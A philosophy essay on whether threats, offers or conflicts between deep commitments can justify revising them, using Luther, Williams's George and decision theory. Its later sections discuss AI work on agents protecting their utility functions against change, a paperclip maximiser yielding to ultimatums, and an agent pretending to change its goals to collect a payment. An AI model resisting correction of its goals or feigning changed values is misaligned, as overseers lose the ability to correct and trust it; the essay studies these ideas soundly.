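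The two explanations are hard to combine. If the threat forces Luther outside his moral life, his own projects do not justify what he does there. If it instead makes two of his projects conflict, he is still reasoning from within them, so only this explanation can make recanting justified in his own eyes.

Suppose that the Emperor threatens to torture Luther himself. Hardly anyone counts avoiding pain as one of the projects that make them who they are. So on Steinberg's account, however bad the torture, this threat could not justify Luther in giving up his theses unless it also endangered something else he held as deeply. Steinberg could say that Luther would have an excuse for giving in but no justification. That fits a prisoner who says afterwards that he was wrong to give in but could not bear any more. It fits less well if Luther decides calmly, before anyone has touched him, that no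 set of theses is worth a month on the rack, which he might do even if he has deep convictions.

The Emperor demands a retraction, which Luther could supply by reading out a statement while still believing every one of his theses. Thomas Cranmer, the Protestant archbishop of Canterbury, signed several recantations in prison under Mary I. He withdrew them on the day of his execution in 1556, and at the stake he put the hand that had signed them into the fire first. Whatever Cranmer believed when he signed, a person can recant under threat without changing their convictions. So the conflict may justify Luther in acting against his theses, but he doesn't need to revise them.

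*Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) suggests a way to describe this. It adds "other things being equal" clauses to conflicting moral incapacities, and argues that the clauses preserve the element of necessity. Luther cannot recant, other things being equal, and the threat to his family makes them unequal. But the offer of a fortune would also make things unequal in some sense, so we need to know which considerations the clause covers. Steinberg would presumably answer that it covers the demands of Luther's other deep projects and nothing else.

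Some threats do demand that you change what you care about. Steinberg imagines someone telling you that you must stop loving your children to save their lives. You might have to live in a bizarre society that hates children, or take a pill that ends love, and Steinberg thinks you could well be justified in doing so. But this case involves only one commitment, because your love for your children is both your reason for taking the pill and what the pill destroys. So an explanation that relies on conflict between projects does not fit one of Steinberg's own examples of a threat.

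### When an offer creates the conflict

Now suppose the Emperor threatens nobody. Luther's father owes 1,000 gulden, and his creditors have put him in a jail where he will certainly die before spring. The Emperor offers to pay the debt if Luther gives up his theses. Luther must accept to keep his commitment to protecting his family, but his commitment to his theses makes accepting impossible. If the threat of torture could justify him in revising his theses because it created a conflict, then the offer of 1,000 gulden can justify him for the same reason.

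Kiener describes a similar imaginary case from Joel Feinberg. A millionaire offers to pay for the life-saving treatment of a poor woman's child if she will have sex with him. If she finds sleeping with him and letting her child die equally unthinkable, she is in a conflict of Steinberg's kind, although he has only offered her money.

Most offers don't create a conflict between commitments, because a conflict requires that one of the person's projects make accepting the offer necessary. A man devoted to his family doesn't have to accept every sum that would make them more comfortable. But some projects are open-ended. Suppose a nun is devoted to ransoming captives and could not leave anyone in captivity whom she was able to free. If a ransom costs *c* gulden, her project makes it necessary to accept any offer of *c* or more. An earlier section defined *R* as the smallest reward that would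 justify someone in trying to drop a project, and the claim was that deep commitments have no *R*. The nun's other deep commitments now have an *R* of *c* gulden.

Steinberg could answer that nobody has bought her, because she wants the captives free and would refuse the same 200 gulden if she had to spend them on herself. That seems right. But then saying that a person cannot be bought means only that the payment has to go to something she already counts as part of who she is.

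### George the chemist

Williams's best-known example of a tempting offer is more complicated than Steinberg's version. Steinberg describes a pacifist who cannot take a temporary job at a plant that makes nuclear weapons, and does not say that anyone in her family needs the pay. In Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), George has a doctorate in chemistry, but his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such research. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

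George's family is getting by, though badly, so he can be devoted to his children without finding that he *must* take the job for them. If he does not find that, the help the salary would give them is a strong reason to accept, but he has no conflict in Steinberg's sense. If the children were going hungry, he probably would have one. Whether the salary can justify George in revising his opposition would therefore depend on how poor he is. This is less strange than it sounds, because the same salary buys comfort for one family and food for another.

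The argument about the zealous rival appeals to George's opposition to the research, not to money, since less of the research might get done if he took the job. Whether this should persuade him depends on what his project is. The job may serve his project if he wants as little of this research as possible to be done, but if he wants no part in it, taking the job would betray his project however slowly he worked. Williams used the case to object that utilitarianism, which implies that George should accept, treats his deepest commitments as just more preferences to add to the total.

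The older man also does not need George to change his mind, because he wants him in the laboratory for George's scruples. If George trained himself not to mind the research, he might become as zealous as his rival, and the argument for hiring him would no longer apply. So even if the argument justifies taking the job, it counts against revising the commitment.

### Whether a baseline can separate threats from offers

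Steinberg might try to accept threats but not offers as justification, so that Luther could be justified in giving up his commitment under the Emperor's torture but never for the Emperor's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a threat and an offer have the same form: *the proposer will bring about C if and only if you do A*. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it may be an offer of lifesaving treatment from a drug company. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on a baseline, which is how you would have fared without the proposal.

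The test compares the outcome that the recipient likes less with the baseline. Let *n* be how well things go for Luther's father if Luther refuses, *r* how well they go if he recants, and *b* the baseline. The proposal is a threat if *n* < *b* and an offer otherwise.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline *b*. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article "Coercion" began the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one in which he is not beaten, so the proposal is a threat. David Zimmerman proposed instead using how the recipient would have fared if the proposer had not been holding him back. If an employer offers very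 low wages to a destitute man on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive.

These baselines sort the Emperor's options as follows.

| The Emperor's proposal | Compared with what would otherwise happen | Compared with what ought to happen | If Luther refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kill Luther's father unless he recants** | Threat | Threat | His father dies |
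| **Free his father, whom the Emperor has unjustly jailed, if he recants** | Offer | Threat | His father dies |
| **Pay off his father's creditors if he recants** | Offer | Offer, unless the Emperor already owes him help | His father dies |

Luther's family stands to lose *r* − *n* if he refuses, whatever the baseline *b*. The baseline helps us judge the Emperor, who is a murderer in one case and merely an opportunist in another. But Luther's two projects conflict equally in all three cases, so the baseline cannot explain why only some of the proposals should justify him in revising one of those projects.

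Luther may care about being the victim of a wrong, and he might refuse to give a murderer what he wants. He might also deny that the killing would be his responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stephen White's view that a coercer unfairly makes his victim responsible for whether the coercer carries out the threat. If Luther's project is *never to harm his family*, he could refuse and say that the Emperor was the one who harmed them. This defense would not help him if his project is *to protect them*. In any case, both considerations give Luther more reason to resist threats than to resist offers, while Steinberg would need him to have more reason to resist offers.

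It is better to distinguish proposals that make compliance necessary for one of the person's other deep projects from proposals that do not. Threats and offers can each be of either kind. A threat to burn Luther's favourite chair and an offer of a new one are both mere incentives, while a threat to kill his father and an offer to save him both bear on who he is. This agrees with most of what Steinberg says, but not with the claim that no reward can ever justify revising a deep commitment.

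### God's promise

Some offers benefit what a person is committed to. In a case that Steinberg raises as an objection, God promises your children long, happy lives if you stop loving them. If their well-being matters to you, you should be willing to accept. But the promise doesn't show that your children are any less worth loving, so it seems to be a state-given reason to give up a deep commitment, with no rival project involved.

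Steinberg accepts that you may take the offer but denies that this is a counterexample. If you are committed to a project's end, you must be ready to act in ways that promote it, but you need not also be committed to *remaining* committed to it. A woman who dies saving someone she loves also stops being committed to him, because she no longer exists, and nobody thinks she has failed him. A parent who refused God's promise in order to stay a loving parent would be putting her own love ahead of her children, which Steinberg calls vain and self-centred. The parent's reason for accepting comes from the project's own end, so it is not an outside incentive.

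This also explains the case in which your children's lives are threatened. You may take the pill because your love for them calls for it, whether someone threatens to kill them or promises to make them happy.

But the reply depends on what the aim of a project is. Parents want their children to do well, but they usually also want to know them and to be there when they graduate. For a parent whose project is to share her children's lives, giving up her love would defeat part of it. Also, if having parents who love you is one of the things that make a life go well, then not even God could keep the promise to give your children all of those things while taking your love away. Steinberg's case works best if we suppose that the children will never miss your love.

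The reply also applies to people other than parents. Suppose the Emperor promises to end the sale of indulgences throughout his lands if Luther will come to believe that there is nothing wrong with them. If Luther's project is to protect ordinary people from the trade, he could accept. He would then gladly defend indulgences, but nobody in the Emperor's lands would be sold one. If his project is to hold and teach the truth about indulgences, accepting would destroy it, because nobody else can hold his beliefs for him. So the reply works for projects whose ends other people could achieve, but not for those whose ends include the person's own belief or conduct.

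### Luther as pope

Steinberg gives one example of an offer that might serve Luther's ends and treats it as a bribe. The Emperor offers to make Luther pope ("Change the system from within, Martin!") if he changes his mind about whether he can renounce his theses. Steinberg says that the offer could never justify him in doing so. But Luther wants the Church to stop selling indulgences, and a pope is better placed to stop it than a friar is. The papacy appears to serve Luther's project just as God's promise serves the parent's project.

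Suppose first that the Emperor only needs Luther to say that he recants. Luther could then become pope with his convictions intact and abolish the trade within a year. Steinberg's "no" seems too quick here, because whether Luther could accept the offer depends, as with George, on whether he wants the trade to end or wants never to deny the truth about it.

The Emperor's actual condition is that Luther change his mind. The offer serves Luther's project only if reform is more likely when he loses his convictions and becomes pope than when he refuses. God's promise is certain to work, because God takes care of the children whatever their parent feels afterwards. But a pope who sincerely approved of indulgences would have no reason to abolish them, so accepting the Emperor's offer would probably have almost no chance of bringing reform. Steinberg is right that Luther should refuse, but the reason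 is that the bargain would not work. If the Emperor gave him a binding decree that abolished the trade in indulgences on the day of the coronation, reform would be likely, and Steinberg's reply about God's promise would allow Luther to accept.

People who take a well-paid post in an institution they oppose often say, and often believe, that they will change it from within. Steinberg's reply makes this sort of self-deception easier, because the justification at issue is justification in a person's own eyes. A person can test their motive by imagining the offer without the personal benefits. If Luther would take the papacy on a friar's allowance, with no palace but the same prospects of reform, he has some evidence that he wants it for the sake of reform.

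### Being bought in two steps

The rule against rewards still allows people to take on a new commitment for a reward, as in the case of the kidney patient. In the earlier example of the orphaned prince, the Emperor pays Luther to love the boy, and years later Luther can keep him only by swearing obedience to the Pope. The conflict could then justify Luther in giving up his theses, even though a payment led to it. Steinberg holds that a project's origin doesn't matter to integrity, so he can't reply that Luther's love for the boy counts for less because the Emperor paid for it.

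If nobody planned the conflict, the best response is to accept the conclusion. Suppose a company pays a man to move to Lisbon, where he meets and marries a woman, and ten years later he leaves his church for her sake. The company's money helped lead to his leaving, but it would be absurd to say that the company paid him to leave. Similarly, by the time Luther has to choose, he is acting for the boy, and the payment is no longer among his reasons.

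If Luther already knows what the Emperor is planning when he is offered the money, then taking it is a step towards giving up his theses, and the rule against manipulating oneself for a reward already forbids it. The case is harder if he only suspects the plan. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that a paid commitment will eventually lead him to give up his theses. If any risk rules out accepting, he can almost never be paid to take on a new commitment, since almost any new commitment might one day conflict with an old one. If a 1% risk is acceptable for enough money, the Emperor can make a hundred such offers. If Luther accepts them all and the risks are independent, the chance that he gives up his theses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So someone who would refuse any sum to give up his convictions may still lose them by accepting many small risks for money, unless he keeps track of the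 total risk.

### Someone who can make conflicts on purpose

These cases create a practical problem for anyone whose deep commitments are known to others. A briber who can't move Luther with gold might learn that Luther's father is in debt and offer to pay the debts, or buy them up and call them in. If a conflict between deep commitments can justify giving one up, but reward cannot, then incentive-insensitivity protects a person only from people who know little about him or have little power over what he loves. It also leaves people with many deep commitments more exposed to this kind of pressure than people with few.

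It looks more like pride than integrity to solve this problem with a rule that a conflict cannot justify giving up a commitment if someone created the conflict for that purpose. Under this rule, Luther could recant to save his father from a flood but not to save him from the Emperor, even though his father would die in either case if Luther refused.

A narrower remedy depends on what a conflict is evidence of. When Luther's vow clashed with his theses, the clash was a sign that he had overlooked something about the Church. A conflict created by the Emperor's threat gives Luther no evidence about indulgences. If Luther had defended indulgences, an emperor who hated them could have used the same threat to make him denounce them. So Steinberg's argument from the overlooked reason doesn't support revising a project under threat. Luther still has to decide what to do, and he can say he recants,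 save his family, and take it back once they are safe. But he has no reason to let the threat affect what he thinks is true.

This doesn't help when the demand is for a real change of heart that someone can verify, as in God's promise. A person might then have to give up one commitment to honour another, and she could at most choose which, for reasons other than the pressure itself. A firm policy of refusing might also have made the threat not worth making, but that is a question for decision theory.

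### How people respond to such trade-offs

Psychologists have studied a similar contrast between "taboo" and "tragic" trade-offs. A person faces a taboo trade-off when she weighs something she holds sacred against money or convenience, and a tragic one when she weighs it against something else she holds sacred.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a boy or on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two boys would get a transplant. People thought better of him for deliberating a long time over the two boys, but worse of him for deliberating a long time between a boy's life and money, even if he went on to save the boy.

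This is close to Steinberg's view that a committed person does not even reconsider her commitment for a reward. But the judges may have been too hard on the administrator. A million dollars pays for a lot of other people's treatment, and an administrator has to think about that. Williams noted that being unable even to think of a course of action may be a virtue, but can also be a failing, such as a kind of feebleness.

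In *Taboos and Conflicts in Decision Making*, Martin Hanselmann and Carmen Tanner (2008) studied how people experience such choices. Participants found taboo trade-offs easy to decide and tragic ones difficult, though both upset them. This is roughly what we would expect if a deep commitment stops a reward from counting as a reason but cannot do the same to another deep commitment.

For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They showed participants hypothetical peace deals that required a compromise over something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some deals contained only the compromise, some added a material benefit, and others added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up a sacred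 claim of its own. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced them. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found that material benefits also backfired among the minority of Iranians in their research who held their country's nuclear programme sacred.

These results go further than Steinberg's thesis about rewards, which says only that money doesn't justify a change, not that it makes people angrier. They give less support to the exception for conflict. When a settler's opponents make a painful concession, he may just learn that they respect him, or that the deal is fairer than he thought. Those look like object-given reasons for accepting the deal, and the concession doesn't give him a second project that conflicts with his first.

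In *The Price of Your Soul* (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 American adults while showing them statements that ranged from the trivial, such as being a tea drinker, to the serious, such as views on abortion. Participants could then name a price in real money, up to $100 a statement, for signing a document that said the opposite of what they had chosen, or they could refuse to sell. Statements that people refused to sell were associated with more activity in two brain regions that earlier work had linked to retrieving rules. The researchers concluded that people treat such values as rules and do not weigh costs and benefits.

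The active brain regions are uncertain evidence of how participants reasoned, because the same regions are active in other tasks. The behaviour is easier to interpret, but it shows only that a participant would not sign for $100 or less. Someone who would sign for $100,000 would behave the same way as someone who would never sign. Signing a false statement is also an act against one's belief, like reading out a recantation, and nobody offered the participants money to change their minds.

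These studies all measure what people do, feel or say. They make it more believable that many people treat some commitments as having no price, but those people could be wrong to do so. The hospital administrator has a budget, and if he refuses to consider what a transplant costs, patients he never meets may die as a result.

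## Conflicting goals and offers in decision theory

Decision theorists usually model a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. The agent weights each number by the probability of the outcome and picks the action with the highest total. Luther and Juliet do not reason like this, but an agent that does can still have conflicting goals, and others can offer to pay it to drop one. Dropping a goal is justified by the agent's own standards if doing so has higher expected utility, under its current utility function, than keeping the goal.

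### Two goals in one utility function

Suppose a benefactor called Ada cares about exactly two things, the number of wells she digs, *x*, and the number of village libraries she builds, *y*. Her utility function is

*u* = 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*.

This year she can afford ten wells or ten libraries, so she has to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The wells are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the libraries 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she digs the wells.

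Ada cannot have both, but her weights settle the choice. They imply that a well is worth one and a half libraries, so the clash is only a trade-off. If a builder offered her eight wells and six libraries for the same money, she would take them, because they score 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing machine whose designers also want it to play checkers. The machine needs a way to weigh the two games against each other, and a utility function provides one.

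Would Ada be better off if she stopped caring about libraries? Suppose that next year she can have either (10, 0) or (8, 6). If she still has both goals, she will choose the second option, which is worth 7.2. If she cares only about wells by then, she will choose the first, which is worth 6 by her present standard. Dropping the goal would cost her 1.2. More generally, let *S* be the set of options she will have later, and let *a*′ be the one she would choose after dropping a goal. Then

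max *u*(*a*) over all *a* in *S* ≥ *u*(*a*′),

because *a*′ is itself one of the options in *S*. If she keeps her goals, she will get the left-hand side. So dropping a goal can never help her if it affects nothing except her later choices.

Conflict between goals might have side effects, though. Omohundro points out that a utility function takes up storage, so a system might delete parts it never expects to use. Ada might likewise find that weighing wells against libraries takes a month every year that she could have spent digging. But then she would be dropping libraries to save time, and she would have the same reason even if the two goals had never conflicted.

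If the captain who left the sea maximised expected utility and cared about both his daughter and his passengers, he might well decide to work ashore, since another wreck would be terrible by his own standard. But he would still care about both, and would have no reason to change that.

### Cyclic preferences

Some sets of preferences don't fit any utility function. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean in 1955 who has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B, and B to C, because in each case you get more prestige for only slightly less money. But you prefer C to A, because C pays a lot more.

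You start with A. You pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now have your original contract but are $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again. No utility function could represent your preferences, since it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A).

If you knew about all three offers in advance, you could avoid this. You would see that after the second swap you would also make the third, and end up with A and $60 less. You would rather have C and $20 less, so you would stop after the first swap.

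Gustafsson therefore describes another version, which works against people who look ahead. In the dean's case, he offers to leave you alone with contract A if you pay him $20. If you refuse, he will offer a free swap of A for B. If you refuse that too, he will offer a free swap of A for C. You reason backwards. At the last offer you would take C, so at the one before it you would take B to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and you would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So you pay $20 for a contract you could have kept for nothing by turning down every offer.

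### Projects that cannot be ranked

A conflict between two projects does not create a cycle like this. The person with cyclic preferences has a definite preference between any two contracts, whereas Juliet may have no preference between Romeo and her family. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses someone comparing a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. It seems reasonable for her not to judge either career at least as preferred as the other. One standard interpretation is that her preferences are incomplete, and another is that they are indeterminate.

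*There are no coherence theorems* gives a test for telling incomplete preferences apart from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you cannot rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. The essay calls this a preferential gap.

A gap makes a person resistant to small rewards. For someone torn between law and the clarinet, an extra £50 a year does not make law the better career, but an extra million might. A gap alone is therefore not a commitment that no reward could shift.

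Philosophers disagree about whether people can exploit gaps too. Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case. Suppose Mia has a job offer from a law firm with a £500 signing bonus. Someone offers to swap it for a place at a conservatory, and since she does not prefer the job, she may accept. Then someone offers to swap the place for the same job without the bonus. She does not prefer the conservatory to that either, so she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up £500 worse off than if she had refused both.

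But Mia's preferences don't make her do this. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests that she could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option she prefers less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has turned down the job with the bonus, she can stay at the conservatory but can't take the job without the bonus.

The essay argues that this policy never forces her to act against her preferences. If it sometimes did, it would be unattractive. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, so she has to take C, even though she prefers B. If her preferences are transitive, she also prefers A to C, so everything she could get by turning down A was worse than A. If she had looked ahead, she would have kept A. The argument assumes that she knows which trades are coming and can predict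 what she will choose later.

Gustafsson rejects such policies. He defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still get. Suppose Mia's sister is choosing between the same conservatory place and the same job without a bonus, but never had the other offer. Under the policy, she may take the job but Mia may not, although their options are now identical. Gustafsson considers this difference irrational and holds that rationality requires completeness. But if Mia remembers what she gave up, it seems sensible for her to avoid ending up with less of the same thing. The policy also leaves her free to stay undecided about law and music.

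*Why not subagents* argues for completeness in a different way, claiming that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance to choices that make those preferences complete. If that is right, someone torn between two projects has a reason to settle how they rank, which would often mean revising one of them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the argument considers only one decision rule, under which an agent refuses any trade that looks worse for one of its goals. Under that rule, Mia would refuse to swap the law job for the conservatory place even if she knew she could then swap the place for the same job with a £1,000 bonus. She can avoid this by comparing whole series of trades, without deciding whether she prefers law or music.

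So cyclic preferences give an agent a reason to change something, but a conflict between two projects does not produce cyclic preferences. If the policy is acceptable, two projects that cannot be ranked give the agent no reason to drop either one.

### Why an agent keeps its goals

The claim that rational agents resist changes to their goals comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions. The argument given in a talk on the paper is that an agent best maximises its utility by maximising that utility and not some other one. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, the agent would go on to destroy what it now values. The argument does not depend on the agent being a machine.

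Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains the point with an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it has not changed its goal yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal will nearly always win.

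The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. Like Steinberg's thesis about rewards, this answer is nearly true by definition. If a person's goals include doing whatever is really worthwhile, the argument gives her no reason to ignore Lindenfors's question.

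### A proof and its conditions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In its model, an agent chooses an action in the world at every step, and also chooses either the utility function or the policy (a rule for picking actions) that it will use at the next step. What the agent chooses depends on how it evaluates the future.

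| Agent | Judges the future by | Takes account of how a change would affect its later choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | The utility function it will have by then | Makes no difference | Gives itself an easily satisfied utility function |
| **Ignorant** | Its present utility function | No | May change itself by accident |
| **Realistic** | Its present utility function | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

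Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility it gets *k* steps from now by *γ*ᵏ, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − *γ*), or 10 if *γ* is 0.9. The hedonistic agent can reach this maximum immediately by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome. For example, a chess program of this kind that found a way to edit its own goals would have no reason to keep playing chess.

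In Luther's place, the hedonistic agent would judge the hypnotist's bargain by the convictions it would have after the treatment, while the realistic agent would judge it by its current convictions.

For the realistic agent, let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the total utility it can expect, by its original utility function, from doing *a* after a history *h*. Let π₁ be its original policy, which is optimal, and let π*ₜ* be whatever policy it is using at step *t*. Everitt and colleagues prove that

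*Q*(*h*, π*ₜ*(*h*)) = *Q*(*h*, π₁(*h*))

for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches. In other words, its later policies do exactly as well by its original goals as the policy it began with. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent ever adopted a policy that would do worse after some observation it might make, keeping the old policy would have had a higher expected utility. Adopting the new one would then not have been optimal. The agent may still adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never be in.

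The theorem also assumes modification-independence, which means that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe after a given outward action depend on whether it has changed itself. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical, but it matters a great deal for bribes. If the Emperor will pay Luther only if Luther really changes his convictions, what Luther can expect to see depends on whether he changes them, so the theorem does not cover the offer. It shows that an agent has no reason to change its goals when nobody else responds to the change.

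### Losing a goal by small mistakes

Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices at the start may fall short of the best by up to *ε* in expected utility. They proved that by step *t*, such an agent may have changed itself so much that its expected loss from then on is as large as

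min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*)).

This bound grows over time because the agent discounts the future. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts for only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ* at the start, so an agent that is careless about small losses at the start can accept much larger ones later. If *ε* is 0.01 and *γ* is 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it is 10, which is all the value the agent could have had.

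These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do this badly. They found that the problem comes from imperfect choices, not imperfect knowledge. With the same *γ*, an agent that always chooses optimally but has a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2, however much time passes. When *ε* = 0, their result gives the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

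An agent can therefore lose its original goals without any conflict or reward, through a series of changes that each seemed to involve almost no loss. People sometimes lose friendships this way, and nobody would look to the combined changes to justify the loss.

### What it would take to buy a goal

Suppose a rich man who dislikes libraries offers to pay Ada to stop caring about them. A hypnotist will make the change, and the rich man can verify it. Ada expects to choose between (10, 0) and (8, 6) in each of the next ten years. If she keeps both goals, she will choose (8, 6) each year and get 10 × 7.2 = 72. If she stops caring about libraries, she will dig ten wells a year, which is worth 10 × 6 = 60 by her present standard. She should accept only if the payment is worth more to her than the difference of 12.

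| The rich man's offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A palace that she may not sell** | 60 | 72 |
| **19 extra wells** | 71.4 | 72 |
| **21 extra wells** | 72.6 | 72 |
| **31 extra libraries** | 72.4 | 72 |

No number of palaces would persuade her, because palaces serve neither of her goals, but 21 wells would. So would 31 libraries, for much the same reason that a parent could accept God's promise. Her *R*, the smallest reward that would justify the change, is just over 20 wells. If a well costs £5,000 and she can spend the payment as she likes, *R* is just over £100,000.

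How many wells it would take for Ada to give up her concern for libraries depends on more than how much she cares about them. If she goes bankrupt and can never build anything again, that concern no longer affects what happens, and she should give it up for a single well, even though her weight for libraries is still 0.4. Omohundro (2013) similarly suggests in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

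Ada would do even better if she could take the 21 wells and only pretend to have changed, since she would get 72 + 12.6 = 84.6. The rich man therefore has to be able to see what she cares about. People usually cannot see what others care about, which may be one reason bribers mostly pay for actions and signatures.

### Ultimatums

Threats can work in the same way. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful agent, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt that goal. The kidnapper can read the maximiser's code, so pretending to adopt the goal won't work. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

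In a footnote, Häggström says that this works on both classical decision theories. An agent using causal decision theory judges an action by what it brings about, and one using evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. But it seems not to work on functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Roughly, an agent using that theory considers what follows from its having a decision procedure that gives a certain answer, including how others respond when they predict the answer.

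A rough calculation shows when a policy of refusing is better than giving in. Suppose the maximiser would make *N* paperclips if left alone, the kidnapper threatens an agent it knows will refuse with probability *s*, and refusing a threat leaves no paperclips. An agent that refuses can then expect (1 − *s*) × *N* paperclips, and one that gives in gets 10¹⁷. If *N* is 10²⁰, refusing is better unless *s* is at least 99.9%. If *N* is only 10¹⁶, obeying is better whatever *s* is. In that case, obeying leaves the maximiser with more paperclips than it would have had without the kidnapper, so the ultimatum is an offer with a penalty for declining.

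If the Emperor would torture Luther's family only because he expects Luther to give in, they would be safer if Luther were known never to give in. But that policy risks their lives, because an emperor who wants to frighten other reformers may carry out the threat anyway.

### Changing goals to influence others

Other agents can make a change of goals worthwhile without demanding it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent might change its own goals to get better at making promises, bargaining or resisting blackmail. The orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The published version of the paper, which Häggström (2020) announced on his blog, challenges only a *strong*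 form of the thesis, in which this holds in every environment.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see its goals at least in part. For example, if an agent promises to reward Alice for being nice to it, she can foresee that it will have no reason to reward her once she has been nice. If it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can trust it, and both may gain. Similarly, if two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would truly hate to get less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have made themselves like this, they will get nothing.

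One strange case is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips.

Each of these changes passes the same test as the 21 wells, since the agent approves of it by the goals it has at the time. But a series of such changes can still be a disaster by the original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both, weighted equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The numbers in the table are invented.

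| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original goal | Value by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay out of the alliance** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| **Join the alliance** | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Fight the third agent** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Give in to the third agent** | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 150 is more than 100. When the third agent arrives, the maximiser judges by the shared goal and gives in, because 200 is more than 60. It agreed to both changes, yet it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. An emperor might lead Luther away from his theses in the same way, by first paying him to love an orphaned prince.

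Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goals, it should also make itself unwilling to change them again unless the new change would serve its original goal better. With this safeguard, the agent would have fought the third agent, since 60 paperclips are better than none. But the safeguard must not make the first change too easy to undo, because a thumbtack maximiser would not trust a partner who could soon stop valuing thumbtacks.

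### Commitments without a price

Both Ada and Steinberg's person of integrity would turn down the palace, because neither will give up something she cares about for a reward that serves nothing she cares about. But Ada refuses because she adds up the results, and by the same calculation she should accept 21 wells. As Omohundro points out, resources are useful for almost any goal, so a large enough sum of money will nearly always serve one of her goals. Steinberg's person would still refuse the money unless it met the demands of another deep commitment or served the purpose of the commitment she was giving up.

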